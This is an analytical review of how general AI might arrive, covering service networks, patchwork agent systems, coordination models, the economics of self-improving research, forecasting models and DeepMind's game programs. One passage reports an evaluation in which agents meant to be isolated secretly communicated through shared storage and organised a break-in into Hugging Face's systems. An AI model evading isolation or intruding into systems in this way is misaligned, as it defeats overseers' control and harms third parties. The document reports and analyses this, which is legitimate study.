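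People would have a more secure role in developing applications than in basic research, because developers have to find out what customers want. This does not show that people would direct the work that leads to general AI, since basic research could come to proceed without human direction even while people still commissioned applications such as translation software.

### Past technologies and human evolution

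In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) accepted much of this model. He found it plausible that services would replace people in most difficult intellectual jobs well before any single system surpassed people at nearly everything. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as they do. But he expected the first strongly superhuman general AI to be a single agent with open-ended goals.

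One of Ngo's reasons is that humans, the only known general intelligence, are individuals who pursue open-ended goals. He gives this precedent more weight if AI progress, like evolution, relies mainly on semi-random search with a lot of computing power than if it relies on principled design.

The usual reply is that AI is a technology, so earlier technologies are a better guide, and people developed those in many small steps through research and engineering. But no earlier technology, whether a single machine or a network, could do every human task, so their history contains no precedent for general AI.

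Both sides were arguing about what form general AI would take, but the choice of precedent matters even more for how it would be reached. People directed the development of every earlier technology, but nobody directed evolution, so Clune could use it to show that an undirected process can produce general intelligence. For now the technological precedent seems better, because companies with staff and budgets are developing AI. It would become a poor guide as soon as AI started directing the research, and nobody can use it to rule that out.

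### Whether complex tasks come apart

Services can replace a general system only if large tasks split into parts that separate services can do. Ngo offers writing his own essay as a counterexample. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of the services model, which he had formed through conversations and reading, and that impression kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand a high-level idea and hand it to another that writes essays.

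Ngo adds that people use mostly the same mental faculties for all their tasks. If many services needed the same faculties, it would be more efficient to build one system that has them and can learn new tasks quickly. That system could still have parts, and he objects only to requiring that people specify or at least understand them, because training tends to find better arrangements than people do. Without that requirement, he says, one could call each lobe of the brain a service.

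Drexler replies, in effect, that most knowledge has few connections to other knowledge. A chemical company needs organic chemists, accountants and mechanical engineers, but it would gain little by merging their daily work. He also cites a translation system with thousands of small, identical networks and a component that chose several of them for each fragment of a sentence. During training, the networks came to specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning, although nobody had assigned them those roles. This is good evidence that dividing labour is useful, but the designers trained the whole system together, so the example supports Ngo's point about learned parts at least as well.

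A third view is that a modular system usually does better on a hard task while data and computing power are scarce, and a single integrated system overtakes it once they become plentiful. Meanwhile, people start using modular systems for even harder tasks. If this is right, the first general AI could be a modular system, and a single integrated system could replace it soon afterwards.

### Approval and competition

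Suppose an AI adviser runs a company and a human chief executive approves its plans. One view is that the executive remains in charge, like a driver who follows a navigation app but checks that it isn't leading down a closed road. Critics answer that the AI would be acting freely while a person stood ready to stop it. In their view, the AI would be the real chief executive and the person would be more like a board of directors.

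The comparison with a board is useful because boards differ in how much control they exercise. Some choose the company's aims, question the plans and dismiss executives who fail. A laboratory whose staff did this would be on the assisted route. Other boards approve whatever they receive, and the trial with covertly biased agents showed that approval alone is weak evidence of control.

Competition could push companies to remove even a conscientious board. Ngo argues that once an executive cannot improve on the AI's strategy, a company has no reason to keep them. Drexler thinks this holds for fast decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, but not for strategy, where the stakes are higher and there is more time. If an AI can make excellent decisions, it can also offer a person several excellent options. He expects senior people to keep their authority, partly because they would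 gain little by giving it up.

How much a company would gain by leaving people out of strategic decisions depends on how long the rest of the work takes. Suppose a laboratory takes 90 days to produce each new model, and its staff spend three of those days deciding what to train next. Leaving the staff out would save about 3% of the time. If AI cut the other 87 days to nine, the same three days would be a quarter of the cycle, and a rival that skipped them would gain much more. Competition may therefore give companies little reason to remove people from these decisions at first and much more reason later, possibly after general AI has arrived.

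### Tools that become agents

According to an older argument, people who build AI tools will tend to turn them into agents. A tool gives an answer and waits, while an agent acts on the answer and sees what happens. This saves time, and the agent can also improve its own thinking by choosing which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to work on a problem. It should therefore outperform a tool that has to wait for a person to make these choices.

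Defenders of the services model reply that separate services could make the same improvements to one another. But connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out would also be easy. Drexler thought the resulting general agent would offer little that services could not. He still expected someone to build one unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to.

The argument has held up well. Companies first sold language models mainly as chat assistants, then turned them into agents that write code or run experiments for hours. But so far this has mostly changed who carries out the work, so even if agents become widespread, people could still be the ones who build general AI, with AI assistance.

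### One broad model instead of many narrow ones

Foundation models are a more serious problem for the idea that narrow systems will add up to general AI. Many readers took the services model to mean that companies would train a separate model for each task, starting with the tasks that were cheapest to automate. This is wasteful when training is expensive.

Suppose, for illustration, that training a model from scratch for any one task costs $1 trillion. A company could instead spend $999 billion on one broad model and then $1 billion to adapt it to each task. The first task costs $1 trillion either way, but ten tasks cost $10 trillion with separate models and $1.009 trillion with the broad one. With the broad model, almost all the spending comes before the first task is automated, and the company can then automate more tasks quickly.

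Companies that want to automate many tasks have a reason to build a general system on purpose rather than wait for narrow ones to combine into one. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, so each run is a major decision that somebody has to approve. Both points favour the view that people will build general AI with AI assistance. Narrow systems can also lose their lead in their own fields, as specialised provers in mathematics lost theirs to general models.

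Drexler published his report in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-2. After GPT-4 appeared, he acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, whereas one general technology could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He also granted that language models had significantly weakened his argument that a single general system would be harder to build, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

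He still considered the model a good fit in the abstract, and he observed that general ability makes it easier to create specialists. He expected the most versatile AI products to coordinate several models. That reasonably describes how companies use AI, but it drops the part of the original idea most relevant to narrow AI. If every specialist is an adapted copy of a broad model, the network did not begin with narrow systems.

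### Patchwork general AI

A newer version of the general-network idea applies to language-model agents. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), argues that general AI may first appear as a patchwork of agents with different skills. The paper describes this general AI as a state of affairs rather than an entity.

Their example is a financial report that none of the agents could have produced alone. One agent receives the request and divides it up. A second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a summary.

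This shows how a group can do something its members cannot, but it is far from general ability. The four jobs are familiar and follow a fixed order, and a person asked for the report. A single agent with a search tool and a place to run code could now do all four.

Tomašev and colleagues also give an economic reason to expect specialised systems. The most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a custom model might still cost slightly less. Companies would then put more effort into software that sends each task to the right agent, and less into one model that can do everything.

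The argument about foundation models concerns the cost of building AI, and this one concerns the cost of running it, so both can be right. A company might train one broad model and then make small, cheap specialists from it. But these specialists would have no skills that the broad model lacked. For a patchwork to be the *first* general AI, the network must become general before its best member does, and low running costs do not help with that. The members need to differ in what they can do, perhaps because they learned from private data or have access to different tools.

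The gaps in single agents' abilities that a network could fill are also shrinking. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not yet handle software tasks that take a person three hours. Single agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### Protocols, hired people and signs of arrival

Agents can combine their skills only if they can find and understand one another. Two shared standards help. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents exchange tasks. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as progress in the agents themselves. The network of agents will stay sparse while fitting them into a business remains expensive, but it could become dense very quickly if the cost fell almost to zero.

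They allow for several ways the network might cross the threshold. Skills could accumulate slowly, or a person or an automated process could introduce a much better program for dividing up work, which would make the existing agents far more capable as a group. The network might also manage without a central coordinator, with agents buying skills from one another. If a company built the coordinating program in order to create general AI, that would be the assisted route, even though all the agents were specialists.

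Some members of the network could be people. An agent might hire a person to inspect a building or give an expert opinion on one narrow point. Tomašev and colleagues would still call the network a patchwork general AI, in a weaker sense, if it set the objectives and coordinated the work itself. Such a network would be on the autonomous route because people would do some of the work but direct none of it, unlike in a laboratory where AI does all the work and people choose the projects.

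Nobody could recognise such a network by testing one model. Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking whether groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks the best groups complete and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. They could also map which agents communicate and look for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information.

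These measures might show that general AI had arrived, but they would not show whether people had built it with AI assistance or narrow systems had reached it on their own. Ownership records might be more informative about that than test scores.

### An archipelago of experts

Some researchers would deny that any collection of specialised systems is intelligent. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) hold that intelligence means doing more with less by applying a few general ideas to many problems, as physicists do when they use the inverse square law for both gravity and electric charge. They contrast this with a vast collection of different calculators.

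The philosopher Daniel Kilov (2026) replies in *Emergence is Overrated* that human experts are much more like the calculators. In one experiment, people read a story about a general who splits his army into small groups that converge on a fortress. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is similar, with several weak rays converging on the tumour, but only three of 15 people found it without being told that the story was relevant. In related experiments, most people succeeded when given a hint.

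Experts are often no better than other people outside their usual conditions. Radiologists did no better than others at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Chess experts lost most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces were placed at random, and expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law. Kilov concludes that if this brittle expertise counts as intelligence, an "archipelago" of millions of specialised AI modules should count as general intelligence too.

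This argument is fairly convincing about definitions but weaker as a comparison between a network and a person. The radiologist who cannot find Waldo any faster can still cook, follow an argument and learn a new job, and the experiments did not test whether separate modules could do all that. A fixed archipelago would need a way to add islands, such as the service for developing services in Drexler's model. It would also need strong connections, because a long project requires many kinds of expertise at once, but Kilov imagines the islands as only loosely linked.

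### Limits on coordination

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) uses an economic model to separate two abilities that a network needs: competence, which is skill at particular tasks, and coordination, which is the ability to work with others. Coordination determines how well a group performs as it grows.

In their simplest example, coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, while writers have the opposite scores. The team's competence *L* is the harmonic mean of its average coding score *a* and its average writing score *b*:

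*L* = 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

This kind of average penalises a weak skill heavily. A coder or a writer alone has a competence of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of each averages 5 on each skill, so its competence is 5. Such a team can beat a group of AI copies even if each copy is better than the average person, because the copies all have the same weak points.

This counts against one advantage that Tomašev and colleagues see in AI groups, which is that agents may be copies of one model and so find it easier to work together. Identical copies cannot make up for one another's missing skills. A network of different models would have more complementary skills, but probably also more misunderstandings.

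Coordination then limits the size of the team. In the example, output per worker is highest at a size of

*m* = 1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1

where *c* is the team's average coordination score. At *c* = 0.75, the best size is six. At 0.95 it is 34, and as the score approaches 1 it grows without limit. Above 1, a larger team always produces more per worker. Imas and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and do not offer the results as forecasts, but the model shows why a small improvement in coordination could suddenly make very large groups of agents worthwhile.

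Current agents seem to be below that point. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues in which teams of language-model agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, often because they lost information when passing work on or did not check the work properly. In another 2025 study, by Kim and colleagues, adding agents reduced performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks where each step depended on the last. Newer models may well do better, but Noam Brown of OpenAI said in September 2026 that coordination between agents accounted for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs at the frontier. He gave most of the credit to single agents working for longer.

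Agents can also coordinate when nobody wants them to. Imas and colleagues describe a security evaluation in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a shared storage area and used it to exchange 70,000 messages. They came to share false beliefs about how the test would grade them, and organised a break-in by 700 agents into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This is evidence that a large network can form and act without human direction. It is much weaker evidence that such a network would become generally capable, since the agents neglected their assigned tasks and acted on false beliefs.

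Whether AI improves first at tasks or at coordination could affect how long people stay in charge. In the model, when AI becomes superhuman at tasks but no better at coordination, human coordinators earn more than human specialists because they make many capable AI copies more productive. Once AI coordination improves enough, some of those coordinators lose their jobs. But coordinating a team differs from choosing its goals, so a network that no longer needed human managers could still work for human owners.

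## Mathematical models of AI speeding up AI research

How much AI speeds up research depends largely on the work it leaves to people. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work *m* times faster than before, and people do the rest at their old speed. Research as a whole then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*m*)

The work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster research can go, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI does half the work ten times faster, research goes about 1.8 times faster. If it does 90% of the work ten times faster, research goes about 5.3 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would raise these figures only to 2 and 10, because people would still need the same amount of time for their part.

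When AI does 90% of the work ten times faster, the 10% left to people takes 53% of the total time, which gives a laboratory a strong reason to automate that as well. But the formula also allows very fast progress with AI assistance. If a laboratory's staff did only 1% of the work, the laboratory could go almost 100 times faster than before while they still set its direction.

Amdahl's law assumes that research needs every task in fixed proportions. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models the strength of bottlenecks separately from the share of tasks that AI performs and its productivity at them. Bottlenecks are weaker when researchers can do more of whatever has become easier, for example by running twenty experiments instead of thinking for a week about which one to run. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one kind of work can replace another. At zero,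 more of one kind is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes.

### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the researcher uplift at Anthropic, meaning how many times faster its researchers would have to work without AI to get as much done. The company had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024.

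He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helped with nothing else, that a new line of code was worth as much as an old one, and that researchers divided their time sensibly. If the elasticity between coding and other work is one, uplift is eight raised to the power of the original coding share, which here gives the square root of eight, or 2.83.

Nobody knows the true elasticity, so Kwa tried a range of values:

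| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel. If the elasticity is low, researchers would have moved time from coding to other work, so coding must have become enormously faster to yield eight times as much code. If it is high, they would have moved time into coding, and a smaller speed-up would be enough. An elasticity of zero is impossible on these assumptions, since code output could then at most double. Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, which gave an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7. His central estimate was about 2.5.

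The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an early METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for their tasks. Kwa calculates that if Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. A colleague of his suggested the code might be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it might have very little value. Useful code output would then be only about 2.5 times its earlier level, and the square-root formula would give an uplift of about 1.6.

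Readers raised other objections. Much of the new code may go into commercial products, which does little for research. Staff may also write more code because their employer measures how much they write. One developer reported that the bottleneck in his own work was now finding good product ideas. Faster coding let him test more ideas, but he found good ones about as often as before, as one would expect if AI had sped up coding but not direction-setting.

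Kwa argues that the extra code must be valuable because researchers wouldn't waste their time. But one could equally argue that the extra code can't be that valuable, so researchers must be wasting some time. Kwa accepts that this is possible, partly because coding with AI is fun. His estimate could also be too low, because he assumed that AI gives no help outside coding. If it made the rest of the work 1.3 times faster, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. The calculation is good evidence that uplift is well above one, but rather weak evidence that it is above two.

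Researcher uplift is also larger than the speed-up of research as a whole, because research needs computing power as well as labour. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to

labour⁰·⁵⁵ × computing power⁰·⁴⁵

An uplift of 2.83 then makes research 1.77 times faster. Doubling the pace through labour alone would take an uplift of about 3.5.

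### When a loop sustains itself

AI could make research several times faster without starting a loop that keeps accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard economic model of innovation and defines self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up even when nobody adds staff, chips or other outside inputs.

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Let *E* be research effort. In a common version of the model, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to

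*E*ᵃ / *A*ᵇ

The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps, and *b* measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. While people do the research, effort has to keep growing to hold the growth rate steady. Each doubling of effort then yields *r* doublings of efficiency, where *r* = *a*/*b* is the returns parameter.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*ᵃ⁻ᵇ. If *r* is greater than one, growth speeds up as software improves, but if *r* is less than one, growth slows down even though AI does all the research.

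For example, if *a* is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 18% less time than the one before when *r* is 1.4, and 35% more when *r* is 0.7. In this model, Good's self-improving machines might therefore improve more and more slowly instead of producing an intelligence explosion.

A loop with an *r* below one could still reach general AI autonomously if it began close enough to the goal. AI could also help people so much that progress keeps accelerating while people still choose every project. Whether *r* exceeds one therefore matters much more for how fast each route would be than for which one comes first.

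### Estimates of the returns parameter

One of the better estimates comes from Epoch AI's work on computer vision, where each doubling in the number of researchers went with about 1.4 doublings in training efficiency. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* surveys other kinds of software, including chess programs, but notes that data collected frequently over time are rare. It also warns that if progress in one area comes partly from software advances elsewhere, the simple model overstates the chance of a runaway loop.

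*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) reports estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with a lot of probability on values above one. Ho and Whitfill consider the data weak and the models misspecified, and argue for targeted experiments instead. The AI Futures Project used values of 2.77 and 1.56 in different parts of an earlier model. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of about one because they put the growth of both software efficiency and research effort at roughly threefold a year.

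The estimates vary so much partly because researchers and computing power have grown together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Suppose software efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year while research labour grows 1.6-fold and computing power fourfold. If labour alone drives the software gains, *r* is about 2.7. If labour accounts for 60% of research effort and computing power for 40%, the relevant *r* falls to 0.9, because software progress can increase the number of AI researchers but not the number of chips. The same growth rates can therefore put *r* above or below 1, the threshold above which software progress would accelerate.

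Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, instead gives rough odds in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* It puts the chance that better software alone would sustain acceleration at about 50%. The chance is about 65% for a loop in which AI improves chip technology, and about 80% for one in which AI helps produce more chips. These judgements assume that AI has already taken over the research, so they do not give the chance that this will happen before general AI arrives.

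### How close the loop is to the threshold

Today AI does only part of the research, so the strength of the loop also depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

returns to research × research effort gained from better AI × capability gained from better software

The product must exceed one. They put the returns to research at one and the last quantity at about 6.5. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. With these values, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

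To estimate the gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with a model from February 2025 that scored 16 points lower and had given engineers no clear speed-up. Anthropic's staff have since estimated their own uplift at about fourfold. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, which puts the loop at roughly 0.6 of the strength it needs to cross the threshold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the loop may be even weaker. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the most recent points may have added more speed than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is strengthening and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

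Crossing the threshold would not necessarily lead to general AI, because the loop requires only the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think these narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than broader ones.

A loop in which narrow AI speeds up AI research can also stall. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper but cannot improve the other. The total cost falls only by about half. Some improvements have a fixed limit. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts that end unless AI learns to improve whatever has become the bottleneck. If the bottleneck is finding new architectures and ideas, general AI would still depend on people or AI systems with good research judgment.

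### The recursive reproduction number

An epidemic spreads when each patient infects more than one other person. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the same idea to improvements in AI. His recursive reproduction number is

*R* = *χa* / *σ*

Here *a* is redefined as how strongly a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. *χ* is the fraction of that potential gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and *σ* is how quickly further progress becomes harder. If *a* is 3, *σ* is 2 and *χ* is 0.5, then *R* is 0.75 and each improvement leads to a smaller one. If *χ* is 0.8 instead, *R* is 1.2 and improvements build on one another.

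The formula does not include the pace of research. A company that hires more people or buys more chips can make progress much faster without changing *R*, so fast progress does not show that AI is improving itself. A loop could also pass the threshold and look like ordinary progress at first. The time it takes to build each new model limits how fast the loop can grow. With *R* at 1.5 and a six-month delay before an improvement feeds back into research, a small lead could double no faster than about every ten months, no matter how much research was done in between.

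Burtsev's simulations assume that general AI would take 24 years without feedback, a figure based loosely on expert surveys. Feedback that never reaches the threshold shortens this to about 21 years. When *R* rises slightly above one for a while, general AI arrives after about 13 years, by which time *R* has fallen back below one. These are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to illustrate different possibilities. But they show that feedback can greatly shorten the time to general AI without causing runaway growth.

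*R* can also exceed one for an industry when it is below one for every laboratory in it. Suppose two laboratories each have an *R* of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's published methods and tools. Together they have an *R* of 1.1. No laboratory could see this from its own records alone, and a self-improving loop could start without anyone deciding to start it.

The fraction *χ* does not measure autonomy. It could be high in a laboratory whose staff quickly check and adopt AI's ideas, and low for a fully autonomous system whose ideas mostly fail in testing. An *R* above one is therefore compatible with either route.

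### Whether computing power holds research back

If AI supplied almost unlimited research labour, computing power for experiments could become the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments already used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while final training runs used the other 10%.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. The table shows by how much research effort rises when labour grows and computing power stays fixed, assuming for illustration that both start with equal weight:

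| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.87 | 2.9 | 6.8 | about 100 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 1.5 | 3.9 | 22 | no limit |

If the elasticity is below one, computing power eventually caps research effort, however many AI researchers a company runs. If it is one or higher, there is no cap, though the returns from adding researchers can still be modest. The AI Futures Project's median estimate corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.87. In this example, that puts the cap so high that it would hardly matter for years, while at 0.5 the cap would matter almost immediately.

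Economists have tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips from changes in their relative cost, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. The best test would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power, which would be expensive. A cheaper test would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

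The benefit of new algorithms may also depend on computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic advances helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would be useless until a company had enough chips to exploit them, and automated research would soon have to wait for new data centres. But researchers may have found algorithms that favour large models because they were looking for them, since companies expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for different algorithms.

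The supply of chips does not have to stay fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. Because the simulation assumes full automation of software research, it cannot show whether general AI would arrive before that point.

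A shortage of computing power makes setting research directions more valuable, because a laboratory that can run only a few experiments has to choose them well. People would keep an important job as long as they chose better than AI. The AI Futures Project builds its forecasts around the possibility that AI will choose better than people, which would give it a large advantage even without more chips.

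### The order of milestones in two forecasting models

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates AI progress in three stages, each of which begins when AI reaches a new level:

- In the opening stage, AI takes over more and more of the coding. It ends with the automated coder, which could replace a leading company's entire coding staff.
- In the middle stage, AI acquires research taste. It ends with the superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher in taste and can make all human researchers obsolete.
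- In the final stage, AI improves itself. It reaches the level of top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, and later superintelligence.

AI that matches top experts at everything meets one of the higher thresholds for general AI. In the model, research is therefore automated before general AI arrives, as in the autonomous route. But this is weak evidence for that route, because the model does not simulate law, teaching or management separately. It estimates general ability from research ability, using a conversion that the forecasters call very rough. With a lower threshold, general AI could arrive while people were still choosing the experiments.

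Research taste also determines how fast the final stage goes. The forecasters ask whether improvements in taste alone, without more chips or better coding, would make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. With their median inputs, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of simulations, each takes less time.

The original version forecast when the automated coder would arrive by extending a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. It was unclear how long a task an automated coder would need to complete, and the forecast was very sensitive to the assumed shape of the trend. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project added an estimate based on coding uplift. The simplest version of this estimate assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months,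 and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. If present uplift were only 1.04, which he considers roughly the lowest plausible value, reaching 20 would take nearly nine doublings, or about 44 months.

The update also simulates training runs, because a software improvement does not affect models until someone trains a model with it. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they do not account for governments or companies deciding to keep people in charge. They estimate when AI will be able to do research without people, which may be well before it is allowed to.

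Kwa built a simpler model, with eight inputs instead of 33. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the growth rate of software efficiency *S* is

(*L* / (1 − *f*))ᵃ × *C*ᶻ / *S*ᵇ

Here *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks. When *f* is 0.5, they get as much done on those tasks as twice the staff would have without automation, and when it is 0.99, as much as 100 times the staff. The exponents *a* and *z* set the returns to labour and computing power, and *b* again measures how quickly improvements get harder. As *S* and *C* grow, *f* rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches one but never reaches it.

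In Kwa's model, AI never does all the research, even though the median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032 and most simulations have research output rising by a factor of hundreds or thousands by 2035. If the last 1% of tasks consisted of setting the direction, people would remain in charge throughout. Kwa adopted this limit on automation as a conservative assumption about speed, not as a prediction about who would be in control. The model has no separate stage for research taste and no measure of general ability, so it cannot show whether research automation or general AI would come first either.

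### A worked example of the two dates

Suppose general AI is four years away at the old pace of research, but the pace has doubled, as METR estimated in November 2026 for Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks. The remaining work would then take two years. Suppose also that full research automation, including the authority to act without people, will come on a fixed date, either 1.5 or 3 years from now.

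| Full research automation arrives | Route at the old pace (general AI in 4 years) | Route at the doubled pace (general AI in 2 years) |
|---|---|---|
| In 1.5 years | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| In 3 years | Autonomous | Assisted |

If automation arrives in 1.5 years, people will have done three of the four years' work by then. AI would do the rest without them, taking six months at the doubled pace, or about five weeks if automation made research ten times faster than the old pace. General AI would then arrive by the autonomous route, even though people had directed three-quarters of the work. If automation is three years away, people will reach general AI a year before automation arrives.

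The pace of research may also keep rising. If it doubled every year from its present level, the four years' work would take about 15 months, and people would finish before automation arrived, even in the 1.5-year case. Faster AI-assisted research can therefore make the assisted route more likely by bringing general AI sooner.

Doubling the pace of research can make general AI arrive before research automation only if the automation date stays fixed. That might be true if a company's policy or a law decided when to hand over control. But if research automation is itself a product of AI research, the faster pace brings it forward too, and a speed-up that applies equally to both cannot change their order. For example, three years of work towards automation would take 1.5 years, and four years of work towards general AI would take two.

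An uneven speed-up can change whether general AI or research automation comes first. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and general AI may depend more on abilities that are hard to specify or check. If so, general AI might still be nearly four years away, and research automation in three years would come first. But choosing a research direction is also hard to specify, so research automation might be further away too.

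The four years, 1.5 years and three years in the example are invented, and forecasters have little better to replace them with. The AI Futures Project describes many of its inputs as intuitive guesses, and METR calls the inputs to the simpler model "basically educated guesses". Forecasters have better data on the growth of computing power and on how benchmark scores rise with it. The returns parameter, the elasticity of substitution, the uplift from an automated coder and the speed at which AI acquires research taste are much less certain. That speed probably affects the order of the two dates more than any of the other three.

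## How narrow and general systems have developed so far

The inputs to the forecasting models are mostly guesses, but the history of AI also provides evidence. Several times since 2016, researchers have produced systems that could do a much wider range of tasks than any before them. For each of these steps, we can find out who decided to take it and how much AI contributed.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

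DeepMind's game-playing programs are the best place to look for narrow systems becoming more general. Each new program needed less human knowledge than the last, and the later ones could learn more games.

| Program | What people supplied | What it learned to play |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Human games, the rules and some hand-written Go knowledge | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | The rules | Go |
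| AlphaZero (2017) | The rules of each game | Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) |
| MuZero (2019) | The legal moves in the current position and the score | The same three games and 57 Atari video games |

AlphaGo began by learning to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions. It then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It started with random moves, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

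AlphaZero used nearly the same method for Go, chess and shogi, but DeepMind's researchers first had to change the earlier program, AlphaGo Zero. That program saved computation by treating rotated and mirrored positions as equivalent, which is right for Go but wrong for chess, where pawns only move forwards. The researchers removed this shortcut and worked out how to represent chess and shogi moves. For MuZero, they designed a network that learned to predict the consequences of its moves, so that it could plan without being given the rules. The programs learned almost all of their playing skill on their own, but they had no way to choose which game to learn next.

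AlphaZero is the name of a method. DeepMind used it to train a separate network from scratch for each game, and the chess network could not play shogi. The method became more general with each version, but every trained system stayed about as narrow as AlphaGo.

Like mathematics and code, games provide automatic feedback, because a program can always determine who won. Chen and colleagues' survey ranks the signals that a system can learn from, with formal checks at the top and a system's evaluation of its own work at the bottom, and observes that self-improvement has been strongest where the signal ranks highest. The method therefore could not simply be extended from games to law. DeepMind's later programs of this kind worked on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as finding faster ways to multiply matrices, and then proving mathematical statements.

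### Architecture search and the Transformer

In 2019, when Clune predicted that learned designs would keep replacing human ones, an automated search had produced the best network on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet. A Google team had run an evolutionary program that kept a population of network designs. The program repeatedly took a good design, made one random change, trained the result and discarded the oldest design. One such experiment tried about 20,000 designs on 450 graphics processors in a week.

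However, the program only filled in the details of two small building blocks, choosing from a list of operations that researchers had already invented. People had decided how to stack the blocks. The program could find an excellent new combination of operations but couldn't add new operations to the list.

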